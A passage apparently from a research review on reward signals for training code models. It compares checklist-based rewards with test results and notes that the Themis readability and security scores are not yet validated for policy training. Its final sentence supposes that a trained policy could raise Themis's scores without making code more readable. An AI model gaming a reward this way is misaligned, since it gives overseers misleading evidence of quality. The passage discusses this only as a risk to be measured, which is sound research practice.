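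Even on repository tasks that have tests, a reward can be useful without agreeing closely with the tests. Yao and colleagues used test results from earlier attempts to write CER's checklists, then trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on the checklist scores. The policy solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% after training directly on test results. Yet when one attempt passed the tests and another failed, the passing one received the higher checklist score only 60.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from judge errors, and some from good work in attempts that later failed. The experiment used only 250 training tasks at a time, so the comparison might change with more.

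Nobody has yet shown that Themis's readability or security scores improve a policy when they count only for programs that pass the tests. Paul and colleagues tested the model on pairs and rankings but did not train a policy with it. An experiment that did would need people to compare the resulting programs without knowing which reward produced them, since Themis's own scores could rise even if the code became no easier to read.
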